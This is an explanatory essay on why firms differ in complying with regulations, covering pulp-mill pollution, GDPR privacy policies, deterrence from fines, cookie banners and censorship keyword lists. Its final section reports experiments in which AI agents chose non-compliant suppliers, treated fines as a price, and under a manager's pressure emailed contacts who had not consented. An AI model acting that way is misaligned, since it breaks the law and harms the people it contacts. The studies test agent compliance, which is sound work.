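Style and organic pollution were strongly correlated (0.76), but the averages rest on very few mills. One Committed Complier had the second-lowest organic pollution of any mill, and the Strategists did better than the True Believers on suspended solids. The sample was also too small for a regression that would separate style from other causes. The researchers rated the mills without using the pollution data, but the managers they interviewed presumably knew how clean their own mills were, and a manager with a good record may find it easier to sound committed.

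The law explained little of the difference. The mills generally complied with their permits, and nine mills in Canada and the United States released on average 38 percent of the organic pollution their permits allowed. American regulators have a reputation for punishing more readily than those in the other three countries, yet the American mills were no cleaner on average. The size and current profits of the parent companies did not predict pollution either. Companies that had earned higher profits in the early 1990s tended to have cleaner mills at the end of the decade, probably because pollution equipment is expensive and takes years to install.

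Local pressure seemed to matter a lot. Two mills in Washington state had the same regulators and laws. One, called TS in the study, stood on the waterfront of a fairly large city, in view of office workers and several environmental groups. Its environmental manager met the groups two or three times a month and invited activists to permit negotiations. The other, JF, was the main employer in a small town and faced no regular questions from activists. TS released 1,271 kg of organic pollution a day and JF an estimated 4,726 kg, although TS belonged to a smaller company. Kagan and colleagues call these local expectations a "social license", an informal permission that a community can make hard to keep.

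Customers also put pressure on mills. A mill that made nappies reduced its chlorine compounds further than any other in the sample because European buyers worried about dioxin. But the market limited how far mills could go. A Canadian mill spent $1 billion on new facilities and began making pulp without any chlorine. The paper was cream-coloured and cost more, and losses forced the mill to resume using some chlorine.

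Managers responded to pressure differently. TS became open to local activists only after its management changed. A New Zealand mill answered a Greenpeace campaign with court injunctions and a publicity campaign of its own. That mill had the worst record in the sample on two of the three pollution measures.

A mill's reputation also affected what the law required of it. When the state agency ordered both Washington mills to control dioxin, it gave TS 18 months to submit one engineering report but gave JF ten months to submit three documents, two of them for review and approval. So some of the differences researchers observe between firms may exist because regulators had already adjusted the requirements to each firm.

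### Is risk appetite a lasting trait?

A firm with a low risk appetite buys a margin of safety, while one with a high risk appetite prefers a narrow reading of its permit. The mill study suggests that these preferences can persist across decisions. A corporate raider, a company that buys others to extract profit from them, owned two of the mills and treated the local community as an opponent at both. An environmental manager at one of them attributed this to the parent company's philosophy. The researchers also compared three Strategist or True Believer mills with three less committed ones from 1990 to 1999. The more committed mills improved on all 12 comparisons, and the others on only three.

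However, the researchers classified style only once, at the end of that decade, and could not explain why a firm had its style. Some styles had clearly changed. After Greenpeace activists climbed one corporate headquarters and hung banners from it, officials there said the protest led them to rethink their environmental policy and hire more staff. Risk appetite therefore seems to last until new owners, new managers or a public embarrassment change it.

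Style also covers more than willingness to take risks, so a mill with no spills may have cautious managers, better-trained workers, or both. The permits set numerical limits, so the study is better evidence of how far firms go beyond a clear rule than of how they interpret an unclear one.

The findings do not apply equally to every industry either. *Motivating Management* (Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan, 2005) found that most reputation-sensitive chemical firms also went well beyond compliance. But in trucking, as Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham (2009) put it in their title, social norms and pressures "are not enough". Trucking firms are less exposed to such pressure because few people know who owns a passing truck, whereas a pulp mill stays in one place and its neighbours can smell it.

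### When firms converge and when they stay apart

Legal endogeneity seems to predict that firms will become more alike as they copy each other's policies, yet many firms under the same law remain very different. Both can be true because firms copy what is easy to copy. An employer can quickly adopt a competitor's grievance procedure, but not the willingness to uphold a complaint against a senior manager. Researchers would therefore find convergence if they counted procedures, but not if they followed what happened to complaints.

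This makes the theory hard to refute unless it specifies what should converge and when. Edelman's account and the mill study together suggest four cases.

| Situation | Policies and offices | What firms actually do |
|---|---|---|
| No court or regulator has yet accepted a model answer | differ | differs |
| Courts accept a common policy without checking its effects | become alike | still differs |
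| Courts check whether the policy works | become alike | becomes more alike |
| Regulators measure results and tighten the limits | may differ | becomes more alike, with some firms well ahead |

Google and Meta were in the first situation when the GDPR took effect, because no final decision had settled whether advertising needed consent. American employers came close to the second by the 1990s, at least in cases where the judge deferred. The third is mostly a prediction, because the court study did not follow employers after judges examined their policies.

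British Columbia's pulp mills are an example of the last case. They cut organic pollution per ton of pulp by 91 percent between 1990 and 1999, and the gap between the best and worst mills narrowed considerably. Kagan and colleagues attribute this mainly to repeated tightening of the rules, which also assured each firm that its competitors would have to buy the same expensive equipment. Employment law has no such simple measure of success. In a review of Edelman's book, Kimberly Krawiec argues that ambiguous law, legal intermediaries and a lack of clear outcome measures encourage symbolic compliance, and she finds all three in financial regulation.

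Some of Edelman's readers think her theory is too pessimistic about what firms do internally. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019) argues that managerialization is not always harmful. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) accepts much of the theory but asks when symbolic structures might be effective. This is a fair challenge, since a policy that a company adopts for appearances can still give an employee something to cite or a compliance officer a reason to object.

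The evidence on employers partly answers this question. Krieger and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly that compared measures for bringing women and minorities into management. Plans with goals and timetables, for which somebody held the employer accountable, increased their numbers. Diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes did little, and some may have harmed minority groups. Edelman and the critics therefore disagree less than they first appear to. Both allow that internal structures can work, and the ones that worked in this study committed the employer to a result that outsiders could check.

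## Do inspections, budgets and fines explain who complies?

Outsiders can check some legal duties far more easily than others. Under the GDPR, for example, an official with a checklist can see whether a privacy policy omits information required by Articles 13 and 14, such as the legal basis for using people's data, how long the firm keeps the data and how to contact the firm. Article 12 is harder to check. It requires the firm to give this information in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, using clear and plain language", but neither the GDPR nor the EU's highest court has specified how readable a policy must be.

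If firms respond to enforcement signals, they should put more work into the first duty than the second, and those that expect close scrutiny should write more clearly than those that don't. Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato (2024), in *Regulatory Compliance with Limited Enforceability*, tested both ideas on the privacy policies of German companies.

### A duty that is hard to inspect

In their model, a firm earns v from its privacy policy if nobody challenges it, and pays k for each of two duties it meets, disclosure and readability. The regulator chooses which duties to inspect. Inspecting disclosure catches a failure to disclose with probability d, and inspecting readability catches an unreadable policy with a lower probability, r. If the regulator catches a breach, the firm loses all its earnings from the policy. Vagueness therefore makes a breach harder to prove, whereas in Calfee and Craswell's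 model it makes the firm uncertain where the threshold lies.

A regulator with enough money inspects both duties. A firm that meets both keeps v − 2k. A firm that only discloses saves k, but keeps its earnings only if the regulator fails to prove that the policy is unreadable, so it can expect (1 − r)·(v − k). Meeting both duties pays if

k < v·r / (1 + r)

Suppose v is 100, d is 0.9 and r is 0.6, which makes the cut-off 37.5. If each duty costs 30, the firm expects 40 from meeting both and 28 from disclosing only, so it writes a readable policy. If each duty costs 40, it expects 20 from meeting both and 24 from disclosing only, so it discloses everything but doesn't make the policy readable.

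A regulator with little money can inspect only one duty at a time. If it always inspected disclosure, every firm would ignore readability, so its inspections have to be unpredictable. In the example, it should inspect readability three times out of five, because readability breaches are harder to prove. Even so, the firm with costs of 30 no longer meets both duties, because it expects 44.8 from meeting only one and 40 from meeting both.

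Ganglmair and colleagues suspect that real regulators concentrate on disclosure because it is easier to prove. Firms would then disclose but neglect readability, and a bigger budget for the regulator would mainly improve readability.

### Longer policies, but not clearer ones

The researchers used the Internet Archive to collect 585,329 policies that 75,683 German firms had posted between early 2014 and mid-2021. Every firm had at least one policy from before the GDPR took effect and one from after, so the researchers could compare each firm's earlier and later policies. The average firm had 36 employees, and 62 percent had fewer than ten.

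To measure disclosure, the researchers had software sort paragraphs into 50 topics and counted how many topics each policy covered. They also counted words, giving more weight to the kinds of paragraph that tend to contain the information the GDPR requires. To measure readability, they used a German version of the Flesch reading-ease score, which some American states use to regulate insurance contracts:

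180 − (average words per sentence) − 58.5 × (average syllables per word)

A higher score means an easier text. The average policy scored 36, with about 18 words per sentence and 2.16 syllables per word. Angela Merkel's speeches averaged 55, and the official German text of the GDPR scored 9. The researchers also used a second index, on which a lower score means an easier text. They chose it because it best predicted which of two passages human readers had found easier in about 4,000 comparisons.

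After the GDPR took effect, the average policy covered about 63 percent more topics and contained about 118 percent more weighted words, after controlling for the year and for differences between firms. The researchers report about 50 and 80 percent because they read changes in logarithms directly as percentages, which understates large increases. Readability hardly changed, with the Flesch score getting about 4 percent worse and the second index improving by 0.4 percent.

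The overall result depends little on the choice of readability formula. A follow-up paper, *Effective Regulation and Firm Compliance* (Gambato, Ganglmair and Krämer, 2025), applied 33 formulas to the same policies. Readability got worse on 22 of them and better on seven. The paper also compared the policies with the minimum scores that American states set for insurance contracts, adjusted for German. Fewer than 30 percent would meet the Texas minimum, and only a few percent would meet the stricter one in Massachusetts and Michigan.

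The GDPR almost certainly caused the increase in disclosure. The law reached every German firm at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with. But disclosure jumped in the quarter the GDPR took effect, and there was no similar jump when the EU adopted the law two years earlier. It is also hard to think of anything else that would make tens of thousands of firms rewrite their policies in the same few weeks.

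The cause of the poor readability is less certain. A firm that has to explain data portability and its legal basis for processing will probably use longer words, however closely the regulator is watching. The older policies became easier to read towards the end, while the newer ones became harder after the first quarter and partly recovered near the end. Perhaps firms polished the part that people read, or perhaps the required disclosures came later and were difficult to write simply. Readability formulas also count syllables and don't measure whether anyone understood the text.

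The average combines opposite changes in two groups of firms. Those whose policies had been harder to read than most improved by about 2 percent, while the others got about 10 percent worse. Some movement towards the middle happens by chance whenever researchers sort firms by an earlier score, but Ganglmair and colleagues argue that the gap had not been closing on its own. If they are right, the vague duty did affect the firms that most needed to improve.

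### Which firms wrote more clearly?

The researchers couldn't observe how closely German regulators watched each firm, so they used substitute measures. One was the number of cases per firm that Britain's data protection regulator opened in each industry between 2012 and mid-2018. This assumes that German regulators care about the same industries as the British one. The table shows how the Flesch score changed for different groups of firms.

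| Firms | Change in reading ease after May 2018 |
|---|---|
| All | −4.1% |
| Up to 10 employees | −4.0% |
| 10 to 250 employees | −4.5% |
| More than 250 employees | −0.5% |
| Industries with no British cases | −4.4% |
| Industries with few cases | −4.2% |
| Industries with a medium number | −4.7% |
| Industries with many cases | −3.2% |

The largest firms avoided nearly all of the decline, and firms in the most heavily policed industries avoided about a quarter of it. But the decline did not shrink steadily as policing increased, since industries with a medium number of British cases did worse than those with none.

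Industries dominated by a few large firms also did slightly better. In the first version of the study, Ganglmair and colleagues reported that larger firms in concentrated industries responded more strongly on readability, and suggested that these firms expected more attention from regulators. In the revised version, which tests size and concentration separately, the effect of concentration is small. Going from an industry of countless tiny firms to a monopoly would shrink the 4 percent decline by only about one percentage point, and the estimate meets only the loosest of the usual thresholds for statistical significance.

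The size result is hard to credit to enforcement alone, because large firms usually differ in technical capacity and market position too.

### One law, sixteen regulators

Germany offers a cleaner test because its firms follow the same law under different regulators. Each of the 16 states has its own data protection authority for private companies, and a firm answers to the authority of the state where it has its headquarters. The authorities meet regularly to agree on how to interpret the GDPR, but their budgets depend on the state parliaments. In 2018, those budgets ranged from roughly €5 to about €44 per firm in the state.

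A difference between similar firms in Hesse and Hamburg therefore can't come from the wording of the law, and it is unlikely to come from the language or the national courts. It could come from the regulator or from anything else that differs between the states. Ganglmair and colleagues partly addressed these other differences by comparing each firm with itself as budgets changed, which removes the effect of any lasting difference between firms or states. But parliaments don't set budgets at random. One might give its regulator more money because local firms had started to use more data, and those firms would then have more to explain.

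Budgets had no measurable effect on disclosure, as the model predicts for a duty that firms would mostly meet anyway. Readability fell slightly less under better-funded authorities. Raising the budget from €5 to €44 per firm would have reduced the 4 percent decline by about 0.8 percentage points, or a fifth. This estimate again passes only the loosest statistical test, and the second readability index shows no effect.

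In the same calculation, a larger budget for the authority went with slightly less readable policies before the GDPR, and the later relative gain only partly offsets this. So the evidence supports the claim that readability fell less under richer authorities once the GDPR applied, but not that their firms wrote clearer policies overall.

The follow-up's ranking of the states doesn't fit the theory neatly either. Readability fell in all 16 states, but it fell almost twice as much in Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania, in the north-east, as in Rhineland-Palatinate, in the south-west. Gambato and colleagues note that authorities in the north and north-east generally have more money than those in the south-west. The budget result is a weak correlation in the direction the model predicts. The German setting rules out the legal text as the source of differences between states but doesn't show that money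 is the source.

### When another firm pays the fine

A firm may know nothing about its regulator's budget but still hear that a competitor was fined. Economists call a punishment's effect on the punished firm specific deterrence, and its effect on other firms general deterrence.

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied 217 large American pulp and paper mills using records from 1988 to 1996. The mills' permits set numerical limits on the organic matter and suspended solids they could release into rivers, and the mills had to report their releases every month. State agencies or regional offices of the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforced the limits in 23 separate jurisdictions. Shimshack and Ward examined whether violations became rarer after a fine, both at the fined mill and at other mills under the same regulator.

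One additional fine reduced the probability of a violation by mills in the same state by about 64 percent in the following year and about 27 percent in the year after that. The other mills reacted almost as strongly as the fined mill. Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect, and an additional inspection had much less effect than an additional fine. Only slightly more than two mills in a hundred broke their limits in an average month, so a 64 percent drop would leave fewer than one.

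Regulators don't fine mills at random, and they may inspect mills they already suspect. Shimshack and Ward therefore allowed for each mill's average record of inspections, fines and pollution. They also used the inspection rate at other mills under the same regulator to separate general changes in vigilance from suspicion of a particular mill. An agency that starts issuing fines may have become tougher in other ways too, and mills may have reacted to those changes as well as to the fines. Mills could also have lied in their reports, although reported violations did not rise noticeably when an inspector was present. With those reservations, this is the best evidence here that penalizing one firm makes others comply.

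The effect fades in the second year, which suggests that a regulator has to keep showing that it will punish. If a regulator enforces through periodic campaigns, as China's does, compliance may fall between them.

The result also limits what fines can explain. If a fine affects all the mills in a state almost equally, it can explain why they comply better this year than last, or better than mills in another state, but not why two mills in the same state differ. Gray and Shadbegian (2005), in *When and Why do Plants Comply?*, found more variation in an earlier period, studying air pollution at 116 pulp and paper mills from 1979 to 1990. Enforcement raised compliance, but pulp mills reacted less to inspections than other mills did. Large and old plants complied less often, as did plants that had broken water-pollution or workplace-safety rules.

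### Did managers notice?

General deterrence seems to require that managers hear about fines and revise their estimate of the risk. To find out whether they do, Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, picked eight serious cases that the EPA had announced in press releases in the second half of 2000. In one, a vice-president of a Denver electroplating company received a 12-month sentence for letting metals run into the city's sewers despite 56 warnings over ten years. They then telephoned the people responsible for environmental compliance at 233 facilities in the same industries and areas.

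Only 42 percent of respondents recognised the case from their own industry. They also underestimated how often regulators punished firms. The median respondent could recall eight companies anywhere in the country that had paid fines in the previous year or two, while Louisiana alone fined 31 in a single year. When the interviewers described the case and asked what the fine was likely to be, 68 percent of those who gave a figure guessed about a tenth of the actual fine.

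Yet 89 percent of respondents could recall at least one fine on another company, and 63 percent said that hearing about a penalty elsewhere had at some point led them to act. They usually reviewed their environmental programme, but 32 percent of all respondents said they had installed new equipment.

People who could describe particular cases were more likely to have acted, but the researchers found no sign that this was because they had raised their estimate of the risk. Those who rated detection and a fine as more likely were no more likely to have acted. These associations come from what people remembered and chose to report, so they can't establish that the fines caused the changes. A manager who cares about compliance may pay more attention to news of such cases.

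Thornton and colleagues suggest two other ways a fine might work. It might remind managers to check that their staff are following existing procedures. It might also reassure companies that spend money on compliance that their competitors can't get away with cheating. When respondents heard the actual penalties, 85 percent thought them reasonable, and most of the rest thought them too lenient.

This is consistent with the paper-mill results, because Shimshack and Ward measured what mills did, not what their managers believed. They attribute the fall in violations after a neighbour's fine to managers raising their estimate of the penalty, but the fall would be the same if the fine served only as a reminder. They treat violations as the result of choices about production, maintenance and attention, and a manager can improve at least maintenance and attention after a phone call from a worried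 colleague.

The two groups of firms also differed. The mills were large, belonged to one industry and were inspected about once a year. About 70 percent of the surveyed facilities had fewer than 100 employees, and the researchers asked about one federal press release, which might never have reached these facilities. Because nearly all the mills were complying in any given month, changes at only a few of them could reduce violations by 64 percent, even if most managers in the state hadn't read about the fine.

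In interviews with managers at chemical and electroplating plants that accompanied the survey, Gunningham and colleagues found that the cumulative effect of years of inspection and enforcement mattered far more than any single case. Fear of punishment weighed more on small and medium-sized firms than on large ones. A firm may assume that regulators punish serious violations without being able to name a case. Two firms with the same history of enforcement around them may therefore behave alike even if only one has heard of the latest fine.

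### Cookies, clicks and trackers

Privacy regulators have used both guidance and fines to regulate cookies, the small files that let advertisers follow people from one website to another. In autumn 2020 France's CNIL published guidance that refusing cookies should be as easy as accepting them, and it gave firms until the end of March 2021 to adapt. This made the standard of valid consent close to a rule, since anyone can count the clicks needed to accept or refuse.

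In January 2022 the CNIL announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook, whose sites let users accept cookies with one click but required several to refuse them. In September 2025 it fined Google €325 million, partly for placing cookies when people created accounts, and the fashion retailer Shein €150 million. It had already fined Google €100 million over cookies in December 2020. The Google cases each concerned different conduct, so the company may have corrected one practice and kept another. The CNIL's guidance, deadline, inspections and fines came close together, so a fall in French tracking after 2021 could not by itself show which of them had worked.

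Comparing countries helps a little. In *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) visited the same popular websites from computers in ten countries in January 2025. They stayed on each page for 60 seconds without clicking and counted its connections to companies that track users for advertising, analytics or social media. The 420 sites that loaded everywhere averaged 4.8 connections from Germany and Spain, 50.5 percent fewer than the 9.7 from the other eight countries. California had the most, at 11.7, followed by Australia at 11.2.

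The same site treated visitors differently depending on where they seemed to be. Since the researchers used identical machines and visited the same sites, location very probably caused the difference. Yu and colleagues say they can show only a correlation with privacy law, and locations may differ in other relevant ways, such as how much advertisers pay for users there. *RegTrack* (2026), a similar project that covers 1,005 sites from eight locations, treats each location as a mixture of laws, enforcement habits and expectations about consent.

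Yu and colleagues sorted the ten countries by type of law and strength of enforcement. Most require firms to get consent before tracking, while California, Australia and Canada let firms track users until they object. Enforcement was strong only in Germany and Spain. By March 2026, EU regulators had issued 833 fines, worth just over €3 billion, for processing data without a sufficient legal basis.

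| Countries | Consent before tracking? | Enforcement | Tracking on popular sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Spain | yes | strong | low |
| South Korea | yes | medium | medium |
| Brazil, India, Singapore, South Africa | yes | weak | medium |
| Canada | no | medium | medium |
| Australia, California | no | medium | high |

Brazil modelled its law closely on the GDPR, but website visitors there met far more trackers than visitors in Germany did, which suggests that a strict law achieves less without enforcement. Enforcement alone doesn't explain the ranking, because California and Australia enforce more actively than Brazil or India and still had more tracking. The only two countries with low tracking have both a consent requirement and strong enforcement. Because they share one law, the study can't separate the effects of consent and enforcement.

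The sites also made different choices under the same law. Of the 420, 119 showed a cookie banner in all ten countries, and 68 showed one only in Germany and Spain. These 68 seem to adjust to enforcement, since several of the other countries also require consent. But 97 sites showed no banner anywhere, although the same German and Spanish regulators watch them. Some may not run trackers that need consent, yet in both countries the sites without a banner connected to more trackers on average than the sites with one. A count of connections doesn't show whether a site has decided to take the risk, misread the law, or left its consent-banner software on the wrong setting.

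## How much of the difference is ability and not will?

An owner who leaves consent-banner software on the wrong setting may want to comply but not know how. A firm that could comply but would rather not has good reason to give the same explanation, so a firm's own account is weak evidence of whether it lacked the technical ability or the will.

### Who writes a game's list of banned words?

Chinese rules prohibit ten kinds of content in online games. Some are as vague as "transgressing social morality", and the last covers anything else that laws and regulations forbid. A company that breaks the rules can be fined or lose its licence, and game companies must also submit their lists of blocked keywords to regulators, according to Citizen Lab's *Keyword Censorship in Chinese Mobile Games* (2017). In Temple Run 2, a player who tries to register as "Xi Jinping" is told that the name does not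 comply with regulations.

Many games store their list of banned words inside the app, where researchers can find it. In *Measuring Decentralization of Chinese Keyword Censorship via Mobile Games*, Knockel, Ruan and Crete-Nishihata searched 836 games and found 132 lists in 113 of them. A second search of 574 games found 167 lists in 129. Together the lists held more than 180,000 different keywords.

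The researchers wanted to know who decides what goes on a list. If city or provincial officials hand the lists out, companies in the same city should have similar ones. If officials set them by type of game, lists should be similar within a genre. If companies decide for themselves, lists should be most alike when two games share a developer or publisher.

To test this, the researchers gave every pair of lists a similarity score, which is higher the more words the two lists share. They then checked whether pairs with the same developer, for example, scored higher than other pairs. The result is a correlation between −1 and 1, where 0 means no relationship. Each list appears in many pairs, so the pairs are not independent evidence. The researchers therefore used the Mantel test, which shuffles the lists at random many times and counts how often chance alone produces a correlation as strong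 as the real one.

| What two games have in common | Correlation, first sample | Correlation, second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Publisher | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Similar approval date | 0.16 | −0.06 |
| Developer's city | −0.01 | not reported |
| Publisher's city | −0.01 | not reported |
| Genre | −0.01 | not reported |

Only a shared developer and a shared publisher predicted similar lists in both samples. Fewer than one in a thousand random shuffles would produce correlations that strong. City and genre made no difference. Companies in the same city share a province, so provincial lists would probably have shown up in the city figures.

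The correlations are small, though. A correlation of 0.23 means that sharing a developer accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in similarity. This is partly because most pairs of games have different developers, and a trait that few pairs share can't explain much of the variation among all pairs. In the first sample, 62 percent of games shared a developer with no other game, so the researchers drew the second sample from a few popular companies.

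Knockel and colleagues conclude that the state pushes decisions about what to censor down to companies. Their study is good evidence for that, but it can't show why companies decide differently. Knowledge plays some part, since the lists include coded nicknames for politicians, and a company can't block a nickname it doesn't know. A developer can also reuse one game's list in the next. But two games from one developer share its lawyers and risk appetite as well as its knowledge, so similarities between their lists could come from any of these. Some lists also blocked the names of rival games, such as Ragnarok Online, which looks like a commercial choice.

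### Cookie banners off the shelf

Website owners can buy some of the capacity they lack from vendors that sell ready-made cookie banners. Owners who use the same vendor have much the same tool, so any remaining difference between their banners must come from something other than the tool.

*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined 680 popular British sites that used one of five leading vendors of consent pop-ups in September 2019. It checked whether visitors had to consent by a clear action such as a click, whether rejecting everything was as easy as accepting everything, and whether all optional boxes started unticked. Only 11.8 percent of the sites met all three of these minimum conditions. The share was 26.2 percent among Quantcast's customers, 1.8 percent among OneTrust's and zero among Crownpeak's.

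Four of the five vendors had some customers with a compliant banner, so their software could produce one. The researchers could not tell whether the other customers had chosen unlawful settings, followed a vendor's encouragement or left an old version running. Some vendors' set-up tools still let customers count continued browsing as consent, even for visitors from the EU.

The faults mostly favoured the owners. Half of the sites had no reject-all button, while no site hid the accept-all button behind a second screen. In an experiment with 40 people, removing the reject button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Owners who merely misunderstood the software would presumably sometimes make mistakes that reduce consent. But a vendor's one-sided default settings could produce the same pattern without any decision by the owner.

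Newer studies disagree about how much the vendor matters. Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues (2025), in *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners*, examined 254,148 sites in 31 countries and found that 15 percent of those with a banner met the study's minimum conditions. The earlier figure was 11.8 percent, but the samples are too different to show that compliance improved. Differences between vendors accounted for 18 percent of the variation in compliance, and the researchers found little sign that regulators' guidance or fines had made a difference. They recommend paying more attention to vendors.

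In *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) credit site owners and regulators for improved compliance. They used web archives to reconstruct the banners on 11,364 sites in 30 European countries between 2018 and 2024. Among the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout, the share that let visitors reject cookies rose from 2.9 to 30.7 percent. In 2024, the share was 55 percent for sites using the vendor Cookiebot, 49 percent for those using OneTrust, 13 percent for those using a tool called Cookies Consent, and 27 percent for sites with no detectable vendor.

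Differences in the quality of the tools don't seem to explain these gaps. Cookie banners improved at about the same time on sites with and without a vendor, and no major vendor ever moved all of its customers to a lawful design. Almost half of Cookiebot's customers still offered no way to reject cookies in 2024, although the software allowed it. In May 2021 the privacy campaign group noyb challenged 500 sites that used OneTrust, and 42 percent of them had fixed their problems by August, which suggests that their owners could have done so earlier.

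The evidence from French sites also points towards will. Reject options spread quickly there after the CNIL fined Google and Facebook, but Dimova and colleagues saw no similar rise after the CNIL's earlier guidance or its March 2021 deadline. The guidance had already told owners what to do, so many probably lacked a reason to do it. But some may have heard of the requirement only when the fines made the news, so a lack of knowledge could explain part of the delay.

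Two features of the 2026 study call for caution. One of its authors works for the CNIL, and its findings are favorable to the CNIL's fines. The archives also missed roughly half of all banners, so the trend is more reliable than the levels. The studies may disagree because the 2025 study compared sites at one point in time, whereas Dimova and colleagues followed the same sites for six years. If a French fine makes owners across Europe change their banners, a comparison between countries will miss much of its effect.

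Owners also changed tools. Among sites with a vendor, the share using Cookies Consent fell from 53 percent in 2018 to 6 percent in 2024, while the combined share using Cookiebot and OneTrust rose from 11 to 44 percent. Dimova and colleagues interpret this as a growing willingness to pay for compliance. If so, a site's tool partly reflects how much its owner cared about compliance, and some of the 18 percent that the 2025 study attributes to vendors is due to the owners who chose them.

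### Privacy policies from a questionnaire

The case that firms lack the means to comply is strongest for small firms, because few can afford a privacy lawyer. Some use a privacy-policy generator, which assembles a policy from standard clauses based on the owner's answers to a series of questions. Nenadic and Rodriguez (2025), in *Automated Boilerplate*, studied these tools in the weeks around September 2023, when Switzerland revised its privacy law along the lines of the GDPR. The researchers used the AI model GPT-5 to check about 14,000 policies for seven items, such as the firm's contact details and the right to have data erased.

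Of the policies on sites aimed mainly at Swiss users, 18.2 percent named a policy generator. Across the whole sample, generators produced at least 16 percent of the policies on the least popular sites but only 4 percent of those on sites among the top 5,000 in any country.

On average, policies that named a generator covered 72.7 percent of the seven items, and the others covered 67.3 percent. The largest gap, 15 percentage points, was for the right to lodge a complaint. Results differed widely between tools.

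| Generator | Policies | Average coverage of the seven items |
|---|---|---|
| SwissAnwalt | 657 | 57.4% |
| Datenschutzpartner | 337 | 84.0% |
| PrivacyBee | 222 | 92.1% |
| eRecht24 | 156 | 45.0% |
| DGD | 121 | 98.1% |
| None named | 12,313 | 67.3% |

Policies made with SwissAnwalt, the most popular generator, scored lower than policies made without one. Its questionnaire offered a section on users' rights but left it unticked by default, because Swiss law doesn't require a policy to list those rights. Only EU law requires four of the seven items scored. On the two items that Swiss law always requires, the firm's contact details and the purposes of processing, SwissAnwalt's policies did better than those made without a generator (92.5 against 78.8 percent, and 100 against 98.6 percent). A firm with no EU users could therefore score badly and still comply with Swiss law.

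More than nine in ten policies generated by the German tool eRecht24 contained the same paragraph, which omitted the right to move one's data to another service and the right to complain. The company's own checklist had listed both as required since at least 2022. Owners had apparently generated a policy once and never returned to update it. A generator thus supplies an interpretation of the law along with the text, so hundreds of firms may adopt the same mistake without knowing that they have interpreted the law.

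The higher average doesn't prove that generators improve compliance. An owner who fills in a questionnaire probably cares more than one who doesn't, and some owners may use a generator without naming it. Between late August and early October 2023, the number of policies on the same 20,477 mainly Swiss sites rose by 1,193, and the number that named a generator rose by 292. As a rough estimate, generators may have helped with about a quarter of the increase, and most owners who added a policy seem to have managed without one.

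*Is It a Trap?* (2023) estimates that privacy policy generators could have produced the policies of about 20 percent of apps on Google Play. It finds substantial non-compliance, especially with the most popular generator, and generated policies often failed to mention the phone functions an app could access. A developer who trusts such a tool may be willing to comply and believe they have done so.

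### When an AI agent does the complying

Some firms now give routine decisions to AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. These firms' ability to comply then depends partly on which model they buy and how they instruct it. Two 2026 experiments tested these factors in simulated companies with no real suppliers, clients or penalties.

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models act as a purchasing assistant in a company's chat system. The assistant had to recommend a supplier of toner cartridges and keep costs in mind. Three suppliers charged between $2,800 and $3,100 but had no environmental certificate. Two had the certificate but charged $5,200 or more and delivered more slowly. The instructions described an environmental regulation in one of three wordings, with one of four levels of enforcement, from no mention of a fine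 to a likely fine of $7,200. Each model faced each combination 25 times.

Compliance meant choosing a certified supplier. Over all the combinations, the models' compliance rates ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 percent. These rates are upper limits, because the researchers left out runs in which a model named no supplier. But one of the three wordings described the rule as "not mandatory", so the cheap supplier was arguably a lawful choice in a third of the combinations.

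When the instructions explicitly required certified suppliers and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time and the worst complied 83 percent of the time. When the instructions mentioned only a state environmental regulation covering such purchases, compliance ranged from 19 to 100 percent. The vaguer wording widened the gap between the best and worst models from 17 to 81 percentage points. Nearly all the models could pick the right supplier, but they interpreted an unclear rule differently.

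The models also differed in how they responded to penalties. Adding an unlikely fine of $2,400 to the flat requirement cut compliance from 100 to 34 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, while five other models still complied every time. The fine seems to have turned a prohibition into a price worth paying. Each combination was run at most 25 times, which leaves a margin of error of roughly ten points either way, far smaller than the 66-point drop.

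Two firms with identically worded policies could thus behave differently because they had bought different models. Both might be unaware of this, since neither the models' benchmark scores nor their developers' descriptions of their training predicted how the models would behave. A firm could learn much of what it needs to know by running a similar test before relying on the agent.

Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, kept the model the same and changed its instructions. The model acted as an agent for a fictional Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff and 415 invented contacts, and had to email a quarterly update. Only 14 contacts were eligible, because recipients had to be current clients, qualify as professional investors and have consented to marketing. One version of the instructions stated these conditions, while the other stated only that the agent "helps the team with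 client communications and quarterly reporting". In both versions, a simulated manager then sent up to six messages complaining that the agent had reached too few people.

When the conditions were stated, the agent contacted ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs. When they were left out, it did so in 13 of 15, and in the worst run it contacted 220 people. Of these, 131 had no demonstrable consent, and marketing to people without consent is a crime in Hong Kong. The agent was capable of doing better, as it showed when it knew the conditions. In those runs it often explained to the manager why it could not add more people, and once it cited the privacy law, which its instructions had not mentioned.

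Voroshilov argues that small firms therefore lack clear instructions rather than resources, because a paragraph of instructions costs almost nothing. Adding a check before each email and limits on which contacts the agent could search, along with the stated purpose and a log, reduced breaches to zero in 15 runs. These results come almost entirely from one model in one invented firm, and Voroshilov has a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance. The experiment also didn't measure how often real small firms give such sparse instructions. And a manager who has never heard of this risk lacks knowledge, even if the remedy is cheap.

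### Means that a firm could have bought

A firm can truthfully say it lacked the means to comply and still be making an excuse, because its means depend on what it has decided to spend. Suppose a vendor offers the invented firms, which all face the same vague rule, software that halves the cost of each step of strictness. The software would cut the ordinary firm's total compliance spending and expected penalties from 3.2 to 2.4, so that firm would pay at most 0.8 for it. The exposed firm also stands to lose customers, and the software would cut its total from 4.8 to 2.5, so it would pay up to 2.3.

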